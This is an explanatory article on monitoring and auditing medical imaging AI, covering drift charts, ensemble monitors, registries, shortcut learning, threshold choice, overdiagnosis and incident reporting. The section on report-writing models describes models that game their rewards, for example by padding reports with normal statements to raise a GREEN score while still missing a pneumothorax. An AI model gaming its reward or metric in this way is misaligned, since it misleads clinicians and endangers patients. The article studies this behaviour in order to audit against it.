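In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested risk-adjusted CUSUM charts as part of a wider monitoring platform at two NHS trusts. The platform is federated, meaning each trust processes its own patients' data and shares only summary figures. Two commercial tools read 898 stored chest X-rays at one site and 564 at the other, and results reached the platform's dashboard in 20 seconds on average. The first and last authors list an affiliation with Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform, so they have an interest in a favourable result.

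The platform monitored the images, the tools' outputs and how often human readers agreed with the tools. But it kept the raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late, so they could analyse images and outputs only at the first site. A hospital investigating a late cancer diagnosis would need records from many months earlier, so keeping data so briefly would defeat much of the purpose of monitoring.

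The software looked for unusual images by measuring how far each X-ray's features lay from the average, and it flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays. This count is weak evidence of image quality because the researchers set the threshold just above the 90th percentile of the distances in those same X-rays. A threshold set this way will flag slightly under a tenth of any collection, whatever the quality of its images.

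The reasons for the flags are more informative, but the figures are inconsistent. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged X-rays had true quality problems. They then break down 66 cases by cause: poor positioning in 43, implants or other devices in 16, and artefacts in 12. These add up to 71 because some X-rays had more than one cause. If 66 of the 78 flagged X-rays had a real problem, the share is 85%, not 90%. The flags probably picked out many poor images, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

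The CUSUM charts tested for a doubling or halving of the odds of each finding. The researchers set each chart's limit by simulating 5,000 runs in which nothing changed and choosing the value that about 5% of them crossed. Four charts signalled a change. One tool reported more cases of a type of lung opacity than expected, and fewer of two findings involving the aorta, the body's main artery. The other reported more masses than expected in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs.

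These signals could easily be false alarms. If each tool reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce four signals on average. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for the number of charts. The expected rates could also be wrong, because the software had to estimate them from an early part of the same small collection. Suppose a finding's true rate is 2% and the software uses 200 X-rays to estimate it. About a quarter of the time, it will find two or fewer positives and estimate a rate of 1% or less. The rate will then appear to double in the later X-rays, although nothing has changed.

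The charts also had no known fault to detect, because neither vendor updated its model during the study. The replay shows that hospitals can run the charts on commercial tools without sending patient data elsewhere, but not how many real faults the charts would catch.

For the third kind of monitoring, four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months. They accepted the tool's output only if they agreed with all of its findings. At the first site, where the readers were experienced radiographers, agreement didn't rise. At the second, where they were senior trainee radiologists doing the work around clinical duties, agreement rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model.

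The rise could mean that the trainees were becoming less critical, or that they had learned when the tool was right. Nobody had established the correct answers, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. No individual reader crossed the control limits at either site, though one trainee came close to the upper limit. Another agreed with the tool less and less. The rise is compatible with these individual results because a test that pools four readers can detect a trend too weak to show in any one of them. Automation bias remains a possibility to investigate.

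### Using other models as a check

Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford trained five neural networks of different designs to look for bleeding on head CT, using a public set of 18,370 scans (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). Their "ensembled monitoring model" counts how many of the networks agree with an FDA-cleared product on each scan. It needs nothing from the product except its answer, so a hospital could use it without the vendor's help.

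The researchers replayed 2,919 scans from their own hospital, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Networks that agreed with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Four or fewer | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Agreement was clearly informative. The product was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one network disagreed.

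But all five networks agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. Most of these errors seem to have been missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues divide the 138 into 21 "positive" and 117 "negative" cases, and their totals match the test set only if those labels describe the product's answers. If so, the product and all five networks missed bleeds in 117 scans. The researchers warn that complete agreement could give doctors false confidence in such cases.

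Shared errors are unsurprising when the same small, faint bleeds are hard for every model to detect. Shared training data could make these errors more common. The public dataset's licence forbids commercial use, but Fang and colleagues couldn't find out whether the product's maker had used it. If five networks each missed 20% of bleeds independently, all five would miss about one bleed in 3,000 ($0.2^5 = 0.00032$). The real networks all missed the same bleed far more often, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between five independent networks would be.

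The software then used the votes to advise less confidence in a reported bleed if two or fewer networks agreed, and in a report of no bleed only if none agreed. The researchers estimated the effect at three frequencies of disease, assuming that a radiologist would correct every error in a flagged case.

| Frequency of bleeds | Gain in accuracy, positive results | Needless reviews, positive results | Gain in accuracy, negative results | Needless reviews, negative results |
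|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on positive results are worthwhile at every frequency, but flags on negative results only at 30%. The second conclusion is debatable because it depends on counting a needless review as equal in weight to a corrected error. At a frequency of 5%, the figures work out to roughly four corrected misses and 14 needless reviews per 1,000 scans. Many radiologists would gladly recheck 18 scans to find four bleeds. In practice the gain would be smaller, because they would have found some of those bleeds anyway and would still miss others after a warning.

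Building the monitor requires labelled scans for each new disease. More training scans generally helped, although the benefit levelled off after about 10,000. Four or five networks were enough. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add that the monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race. A hospital would therefore have to check the monitor for the same weaknesses as the product. The researchers also suggest tracking agreement over months to detect drift, but the study didn't test this.

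### Radiologists' reports and the Assess-AI registry

Comparing a tool's results with radiologists' reports by hand is a fairly common way to monitor AI, according to an interview study by Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Reading the reports takes so long that hospitals usually check only a sample. Ten interviewees were not monitoring their AI, mainly because many of their projects were at an early stage.

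A small sample will contain few of the most important errors, which are missed cases of disease. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a tool with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 10,000 scans. It misses 20 patients and labels about 9,400 scans as clear. A radiologist who checks 500 of the clear scans at random will find about one miss. Software that compares all 10,000 results with the radiologists' reports could find every miss that the radiologists had caught.

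The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, runs a registry called Assess-AI that monitors AI outputs for many hospitals. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* describe the process. Each hospital removes identifying details, except the scan date, and then submits the AI result, the radiologist's report, the patient's demographics, and data about the scan, such as the equipment and protocol. A commercial language model reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported a bleed. The registry compares that answer with the AI result and calculates concordance, the share of cases where they agree. Hospitals can compare their figures with national benchmarks and with similar hospitals, and can look up individual disagreements on their own systems.

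The registry covers at least 12 uses, including brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and neck fractures, according to the ACR. The listed fees run from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations, with a $500 registration charge for newcomers to the ACR's registries. In Radiology Business' undated interview *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, the ACR's chief executive said four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining. The ACR's announcement and FAQs describe how the registry works but give no example of a fault it caught.

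The ACR calls the language model's answers "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that such models make mistakes. Even rare mistakes matter when the disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a bleed, every report is correct, and the language model misreads 1% of reports. It correctly labels 99 of the bleeds but also labels 99 patients without a bleed as having one. A perfect AI tool would then appear to detect only 99 of 198 bleeds, a sensitivity of 50%. Correcting this takes fairly little work, because a person needs to reread only the 100 or so reports on which the language model and the tool disagree.

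More basically, the report itself can be wrong. As in the Dublin study, a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist miss doesn't count against the tool, and a bleed that only the tool finds counts as a false alarm. Reports can also be deliberately vague, and a phrase such as "a tiny bleed can't be excluded" doesn't fit the positive or negative answer in the ACR's sample prompt.

Experiments on automation bias suggest that radiologists who have seen the AI result may also copy its errors. If the tool is then measured against their reports, it can look better while care gets worse. Suppose 100 patients have bleeds and the tool finds 80. At first, radiologists find those 80 and 18 of the 20 that the tool missed. The reports contain 98 bleeds, so the tool's apparent sensitivity is 80/98, or 82%. A year later, the radiologists rely on the tool more and find only 8 of the 20. The reports now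 contain 88 bleeds, so apparent sensitivity rises to 91%, even though the tool hasn't changed and ten more patients have a missed bleed.

A hospital can check an imaging AI tool against labels that the tool hasn't influenced. Radiologists can record their own reading of a random sample of scans before they see the AI result, and the hospital can compare a sample of the tool's results with later scans and diagnoses. Both methods take more work than using a language model to read radiology reports.

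Benchmarks can mislead too, because two hospitals with different patients could get very different results from the same working tool, as the Dublin estimates for wards and outpatients suggest. Comparing a hospital only with similar ones reduces this problem, provided they are matched on how common the disease is as well as on size and region.

### Too few positives

Even with perfect reports, small numbers would make a fall in sensitivity hard to detect. If 1% of scanned patients have a disease, 10,000 patients include only 100 cases. If the tool flags 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. A fall from 90% to 85% would usually go unnoticed, although the tool would then miss 15 of every 100 cases instead of 10.

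Overall concordance is even less useful for detecting a fall in sensitivity. If 1% of scans show the disease, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity agrees with correct reports in 94.95% of cases. If its sensitivity falls to 60%, concordance falls only to 94.65%. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small between two batches of 10,000 scans. A dashboard that shows only the overall figure could therefore look reassuring during a serious failure, so a hospital should calculate concordance separately for positive and negative reports.

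Pooling data across hospitals gives more precise figures. Twenty hospitals like this one would have 2,000 positives between them, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 1.3 percentage points and to detect a faulty new version that all of them had installed. Pooling would help much less with a local fault. If a scanner upgrade cut sensitivity from 90% to 60% at one of the 20 hospitals, the pooled figure would fall only to 88.5%. That hospital would have to look at its own results, where a drop from 90 detected patients to 60 is large enough to see.

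### The ACR practice parameter and the ECRI contract

*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026) notes that US radiology practices don't have to monitor their AI continuously. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine have now published advice on such monitoring in a "practice parameter", which the ACR's council approved in 2026 and which took effect on 1 October.

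The ACR parameter recommends that each practice set up a governance group, keep a list of its AI tools and their versions, and test each tool on local data against measures agreed beforehand. Its brief advice on monitoring is that practices should track each tool's performance and review any harm that AI may have contributed to. They may also record how often radiologists override a tool, which could reveal either a failing tool or a user who needs more training. The ACR states that the document is educational and doesn't set a legal standard of care.

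The ACR's announcement says the parameter helps practices define "stop rules", but the parameter contains none and sets no numerical limits, so each hospital has to write its own. For a bleed detector, a rule might be to switch the tool off if it misses three large bleeds in a month, or if a CUSUM chart reaches its limit and nobody can explain why within a week. Without such a rule, staff may keep watching a chart worsen because nobody has the authority to act.

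In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues argue that hospitals shouldn't have to monitor AI outputs alone. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment, and suggest that the ACR include real-time monitoring in its accreditation of hospitals. Their proposal would favour methods like their own, but it would also help small hospitals that have no data scientists.

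On 3 December 2026, ECRI announced that the FDA had contracted it to build a system for monitoring AI devices in US hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from a group of hospitals, publish the results through a public online tool with dashboards, and test selected devices in its own laboratory. The laboratory tests could be especially valuable because they don't depend on radiologists' reports.

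Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so there are no results yet. ECRI still has to define its performance measures. If it judges the devices mainly by their agreement with radiologists' reports, the new system will have the same blind spot as the registry, but on a national scale.

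## Audits that found the wrong objective

A tool can agree with radiologists' reports for years and still fail patients, because agreement with reports isn't the clinical goal. Finding this kind of failure requires an audit that compares what the developer built the tool to do with what its users need.

The mismatch can arise in four ways. The training label can be a poor proxy for the clinical goal. The model can learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. The metric or alert threshold can fail to reflect how much worse some errors are than others. The target itself, such as detecting every cancer, can differ from what benefits the patient.

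### Health cost as a proxy for need

The clearest case of a bad proxy comes from outside imaging. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software scores patients to help decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used products.

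Outside auditors usually see only a product's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs and training objective, along with medical records and bills for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

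The software didn't use race as an input. The problem was its label, the patient's medical costs in the following year. It predicted those costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. The cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients.

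To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
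| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Human review had a much smaller effect. Doctors could consider other information alongside the scores, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been selected at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the problem, but the analysis used stored records and doesn't show that anyone received better care.

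The abstract's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate warrants more caution because it comes from a simulation that swapped patients using their actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance. The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy for health, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

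Imaging labels can have the same weakness. Emma Pierson and colleagues reported in 2021 that radiologists' standard grades for knee arthritis explained only 9% of the racial gap in knee pain. A model trained to predict patients' own pain ratings from the same kind of X-rays explained 43%. A model trained to copy the grades would have agreed with radiologists but missed much of what was causing the patients' pain.

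### Hospital markers and chest drains

A chest X-ray contains clues about where and why staff took it, and a model can use them instead of signs of disease. In one of the best-known demonstrations, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on some of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

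A network trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined collection. The networks could easily have learned to do this, since they could identify the hospital system in more than 99.9% of cases.

Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was at each site. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test set. A tenfold difference improved performance on the internal test set but not in Indiana. These results make the hospital shortcut a much more convincing explanation than ordinary differences between patients.

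Early COVID-19 models had a similar flaw. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that many studies took their non-COVID images from a collection of children aged 1 to 5. A model could score well by telling a small child's chest from an adult's.

A chest drain is a more dangerous shortcut because it looks medically relevant. Doctors insert this tube to treat a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and collapses it. A model that recognises the tube will perform well on treated patients, but the patients who need an alert don't have a drain yet.

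Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for the general problem of a model performing differently across unlabelled subgroups in the data. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, report that the network in the 2019 chest-drain test had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

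### Shortcuts in current models

Newer models learn from far more images, often by matching X-rays to the text of radiologists' reports. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models. They compared performance on pneumothorax between a group in which every affected patient had a drain and a group in which none did.

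Five of the six models did better when the patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The abstract says that all six did better, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP. That exception isn't reassuring, because CXR-CLIP detected pneumothorax no better than chance in another of the paper's tests.

These gaps suggest a shortcut but don't prove one. Doctors tend to drain larger lung collapses, which are also easier to see, so a model that ignored drains might still do better on X-rays that show a drain.

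Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the six models, MedCLIP, more closely. They left the model unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its internal features, using X-rays from the NIH. The final classifier's AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the 2019 study. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was also higher for those with drains, as would be expected if the classifier treated the drain as a sign of the disease.

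The small gap may be misleading because the drain labels were poor. Software produced the labels for X-rays without a pneumothorax, and when the researchers looked at five images, they found drains in three labelled "no drain". The software also labelled 46% of the test X-rays without a pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems implausibly high. Mixing up X-rays with and without drains would tend to hide a real difference between the two groups.

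Editing an image gives a more direct test because the patient stays the same. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that adds a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. In every model tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for others; fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Ark+, a large general-purpose X-ray model, relied least on such cues, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other findings.

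The generator may have caused part of this effect. Ark+ and another large model, ElixrB, tended to predict fluid in the lungs no matter which disease the researchers had added, perhaps because the edited images shared a faint haze.

Together, the three studies make it likely that shortcuts persist in recent research models, but they don't show how common shortcuts are in products that hospitals buy.

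### Thresholds and the cost of errors

A model with a good label and no shortcuts can still use the wrong threshold. Suppose that a missed cancer does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, and count the harm of a false alarm as 1. If a scan has a probability $p$ of showing cancer, leaving it unflagged costs $19p$ on average and flagging it costs $1-p$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

$$19p > 1-p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1+19} = 5\%.$$

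If missing an abnormality does far more harm than raising a false alarm, a scan that is 94% likely to be normal should still get a flag. A developer who maximises accuracy would leave it unflagged, because accuracy counts both errors equally and so puts the threshold at 50%.

The difference is large when disease is rare. The table applies the same costs to 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer.

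| Policy | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call every scan normal | 100 | 0 | 99% | 1,900 |
| Use a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 10 | 990 | 90% | 1,180 |
| Flag every scan | 0 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 |

The policy with the highest accuracy finds no cancers at all. The tool makes ten times as many errors but does much less harm.

The 5% rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 5 in 100 scans with a score of 5% show cancer. Calibration is not a safe assumption, because for three of the six models that Sourget and colleagues tested, every predicted probability was close to 50%. Two of the three still ranked patients fairly well, but a 5% threshold would have flagged everyone.

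*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* shows how a maker's choice of setting can change how much chest X-ray software misses. On its own, the software found 95.3% of lung nodules when optimised for sensitivity and 89.4% when optimised for specificity, a difference of 59 missed nodules per 1,000. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the specificity-optimised form is worthwhile only if it avoids more than 1,121 false alarms per 1,000 nodules.

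The software's setting mattered much less once radiologists made the final decision. With the software's help, they found 90.8% of nodules at the first setting and 89.8% at the second. An audit of a threshold should therefore count errors in the final reports as well as in the software's output.

### Rewards for report-writing models

Developers have often scored models that draft radiology reports by text similarity, which measures how many words or phrases a draft shares with the radiologist's report. This can rate a dangerous draft above an acceptable one. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a small left pneumothorax." The draft "There is no small left pneumothorax" has the opposite meaning, but a simple word-overlap score would give it 83% because five of its six words match. The draft "A little air surrounds the left lung" is roughly correct but would score only 29%, because two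 of its seven words match.

The problem can get worse with reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to increase those scores, called rewards. In a hypothetical orthopaedic example from Winkler and colleagues, a model rewarded whenever its recommended antibiotics cover the bacteria involved may learn to recommend broad treatment for everyone, including patients who need no antibiotics. A report-writing model could similarly learn to produce standard phrases about normal anatomy, since most reports contain many of them.

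Rewarding clinical content instead of wording helps, but models can exploit that too. In 2024, Dennis Hein and colleagues at Stanford trained models that write chest X-ray reports to favour drafts that a language model had rated highly. The rating, called GREEN, counts the findings that match the radiologist's report ($M$) and the clinically significant errors ($E$):

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M+E}.$$

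Average ratings rose by up to 57.4%, but some versions of the training made the reports up to 3.2 times as long. Four radiologists preferred the new reports to the old ones in up to 62% of comparisons and marked down the wordy ones. The training therefore improved the reports, but by less than the ratings alone would suggest.

The formula is a likely reason for the extra length. A draft with two correct findings that misses a pneumothorax scores 2/3, or 67%. If the model adds six correct statements about normal anatomy that also appear in the radiologist's report, the score rises to 8/9, or 89%, even though the draft still misses the pneumothorax. Auditors of such a model should count missed serious findings separately, so that correct but unimportant statements can't offset them.

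### Detection without benefit

A cancer detector can harm patients by finding real cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death, which is called overdiagnosis. These patients get the anxiety and side effects of treatment but no benefit.

The starkest example is from South Korea and didn't involve AI. Many clinics began offering thyroid ultrasound scans to people without symptoms. Hyeong Sik Ahn and colleagues reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen 15-fold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths had hardly changed. Most of the patients had surgery. Of those who did, about 11% lost normal function in the glands that control calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

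A biopsy can't reveal overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer under the microscope. If a developer trained a detector on biopsy-proven thyroid cancers, every overdiagnosed case it found would count as a success. Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing screened and unscreened groups, ideally in a randomised trial. Screening finds some cancers early, so the screened group has more diagnoses at first. If the unscreened group never catches up, the remaining excess is overdiagnosis.

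In 2012, an independent British panel led by Michael Marmot used randomised trials to estimate the effects of breast screening. It found that for every 10,000 women invited for 20 years from the age of 50, screening prevents an estimated 43 deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnoses an estimated 129 women. A more sensitive AI tool could increase either number, and measuring its sensitivity wouldn't show which.

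Measuring the benefit of AI devices requires studies of what happens to patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found very few in their *PLOS Digital Health* review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three devices (0.2%) had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, which meant that the trial's main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the registered trials.

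The true number of evaluated devices is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's clearance summaries, which are unlikely to mention trials that began after clearance, and they didn't systematically look for unregistered studies. But even a tenfold undercount would leave about 98% of the devices without such evidence. They also didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, so the figures can't show whether AI devices are worse in this respect.

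### How to carry out an audit

Consider a hospital that wants to audit a tool that alerts emergency doctors to a pneumothorax.

The auditors should start by restating the clinical goal without mentioning the tool. Here, the goal might be for patients with an untreated pneumothorax to get treatment sooner and have fewer complications. This makes it clear that patients who already have a drain shouldn't count towards the tool's success.

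Next, the auditors should find out who or what decided which training images showed a pneumothorax, and how many of those images contained drains. In the NIH test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, 1,692 of the 2,665 X-rays with a pneumothorax (63%) also had a drain. The auditors should also look at some of the images themselves. Pedersen and colleagues found a greyed-out image in one public chest X-ray collection and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in another.

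The third step is to test subgroups, because an average can hide a serious failure. If a tool finds 94% of common cases but only 50% of a type that makes up a tenth of the total, its overall sensitivity is still 89.6%. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises testing each relevant group separately, including groups defined by medical characteristics, demographics and scanning equipment.

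This requires records of which group each patient belongs to, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the records developers can most easily get don't always match the groups in which models fail. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find these groups. Experts can add more detailed labels, reviewers can look for patterns in the tool's errors, or software can sort the images into clusters. Reports from clinicians may also suggest a group to check.

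The auditors can then remove a suspected cue, for example by building a test set in which it no longer predicts the disease. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training data in which a drain appears in 75% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and 25% of X-rays without one. Its test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. A model that detected only drains would be right 75% of the time on data like the training set but 50% on the balanced set.

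Auditors can also hide part of the image. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still classified chest X-rays well after researchers masked out the lungs. If the pneumothorax tool still performed well with the lungs masked, it would clearly be using something other than the collapsed lung. Masking the drain instead would show how much the tool depends on it, although the unfamiliar black patch could itself affect the tool's output.

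The hospital should measure outcomes, such as the time to treatment and the number of complications. Comparing the months before and after the tool's arrival is easy, but changes in staffing or patients could distort the comparison. Switching the alerts on only in randomly chosen weeks would be more reliable. One hospital may have too few cases to detect a difference in complications, so several may need to pool their results.

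### Why drift detectors and signatures miss this threat

If a model's objective was already wrong during a drift detector's reference period, patients can continue to be harmed without any change for the detector to flag. The cost-prediction software could have passed every check for years because it predicted cost accurately. Correcting its label would have changed the scores and might have set off an alarm.

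A signature check doesn't help either, because a model with the wrong objective can be exactly the one its maker released.

### Disagreement about the right objective

Sometimes the objective that an audit questions was chosen deliberately. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that predicting cost was reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money and patients with high future costs might benefit most. They favour labels closer to health because such programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration, not spending in general. But a health system with a fixed budget could reasonably give cost some weight, as the manufacturer's combined label did.

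By the Marmot panel's figures, three women are overdiagnosed for every death prevented. A woman may gladly accept that risk or prefer to avoid unnecessary surgery, and more data on the model's accuracy cannot show which choice is right.

The same is true of the 19-to-1 ratio. If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 5% to 1%. A patient whose mother died of a late-diagnosed cancer might prefer that threshold, but the extra follow-up scans could delay care for other people. The right ratio also depends on the disease, since missing a slow-growing tumour may do little harm if another scan is due in a year.

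A maker that sells a tool with one fixed threshold chooses the balance between misses and false alarms for the hospital. It would be better for the maker to publish the expected rates of both at several thresholds, so that doctors and patients' representatives can choose one and record why.

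## What clinicians report about AI errors

A radiologist who uses a tool every day may notice that its threshold is wrong, or that its alerts don't help patients, long before anyone audits it. But the hospital learns of the problem only if the radiologist connects it to the software and takes the time to report it.

### How radiologists monitor their tools

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* is based on interviews with 16 radiologists between April and June 2024, ten in Europe and six in the United States. Jamie Chow, who interviewed them, worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of them. He had approached 36 radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it. Those who agreed probably cared more about monitoring than most radiologists, yet ten of the 16 did no monitoring.

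Some participants compared AI results with reports by hand and also saved doubtful cases in a PACS folder for the AI team. Others scanned a QR code to open a feedback form, or sent anonymised scans to the vendor. Two used surveys, which could include patients and the doctors who order scans. Only one, in the United States, described using language software to compare reports with AI results automatically.

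Participants most often complained about a lack of time. One had done the work unpaid, and another said the vendor hadn't set up a way to send feedback. Participants also wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event" because they didn't know what to report. Some distrusted agree and disagree buttons because busy users ignore them, and one said that "you often click the errors rather than the normals".

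Larger surveys also suggest that monitoring is patchy. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) cites a later survey of the society's members, in which only 29% of those using AI devices said they were familiar with the EU's device regulation and its rules on monitoring products after sale. Neither figure measures how often the tools fail.

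### Incident reports and recalls

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, while doctors and nurses report voluntarily. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 AI devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

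Another analysis covered 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. According to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), 16% of those reports described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. Macquarie University's summary of the analysis, *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, adds that problems with how people used the devices were more likely to lead to harm than errors in the algorithms were. Monitoring only the model's accuracy would miss many of those problems.

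*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), including 30 of the 692 radiology devices (4.3%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

The researchers also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. The table shows some of the problems they found. One device can appear in several rows.

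| Type of problem | Devices with the problem | Of these, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Use of the device | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Interface between user and device | 7 | 4 (57%) |

Ren and colleagues write that problems of use "most often triggered recalls", but their data show only that the problem and the recall concerned the same device. Some recalls may also have concerned a faulty part in a scanner that included AI, rather than the AI itself, because manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of standalone software.

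The researchers found no matching report or notice in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a dangerous tool will first attract a series of public reports.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to which devices are dangerous. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 275 reports about a single blood glucose monitor. Many attributed the problem to user error, including one in which the user had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips. None of these studies can give an error rate, because the databases don't record how many patients each device examined.

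### Why errors go unreported

*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives three reasons why staff underreport problems with medical devices in general: they don't realise that a device was involved, they don't know how to report the problem, or they work where reporting is rare. Problems with imaging AI are also hard to recognise, because a cancer found a year after a clear scan looks like an ordinary miss, and the doctor may have no record of what the AI displayed.

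These losses multiply. If a tool makes $E$ errors, the expected number of reports is

$$R = E \times p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{attribute}} \times p_{\text{report}},$$

where each probability applies to the errors that remain after the previous step. Suppose a tool makes 200 errors, staff notice half of them, connect half of those to the software and report a fifth of the rest. The hospital receives ten reports. If the tool then makes twice as many errors while tired staff report half as often, it still receives ten.

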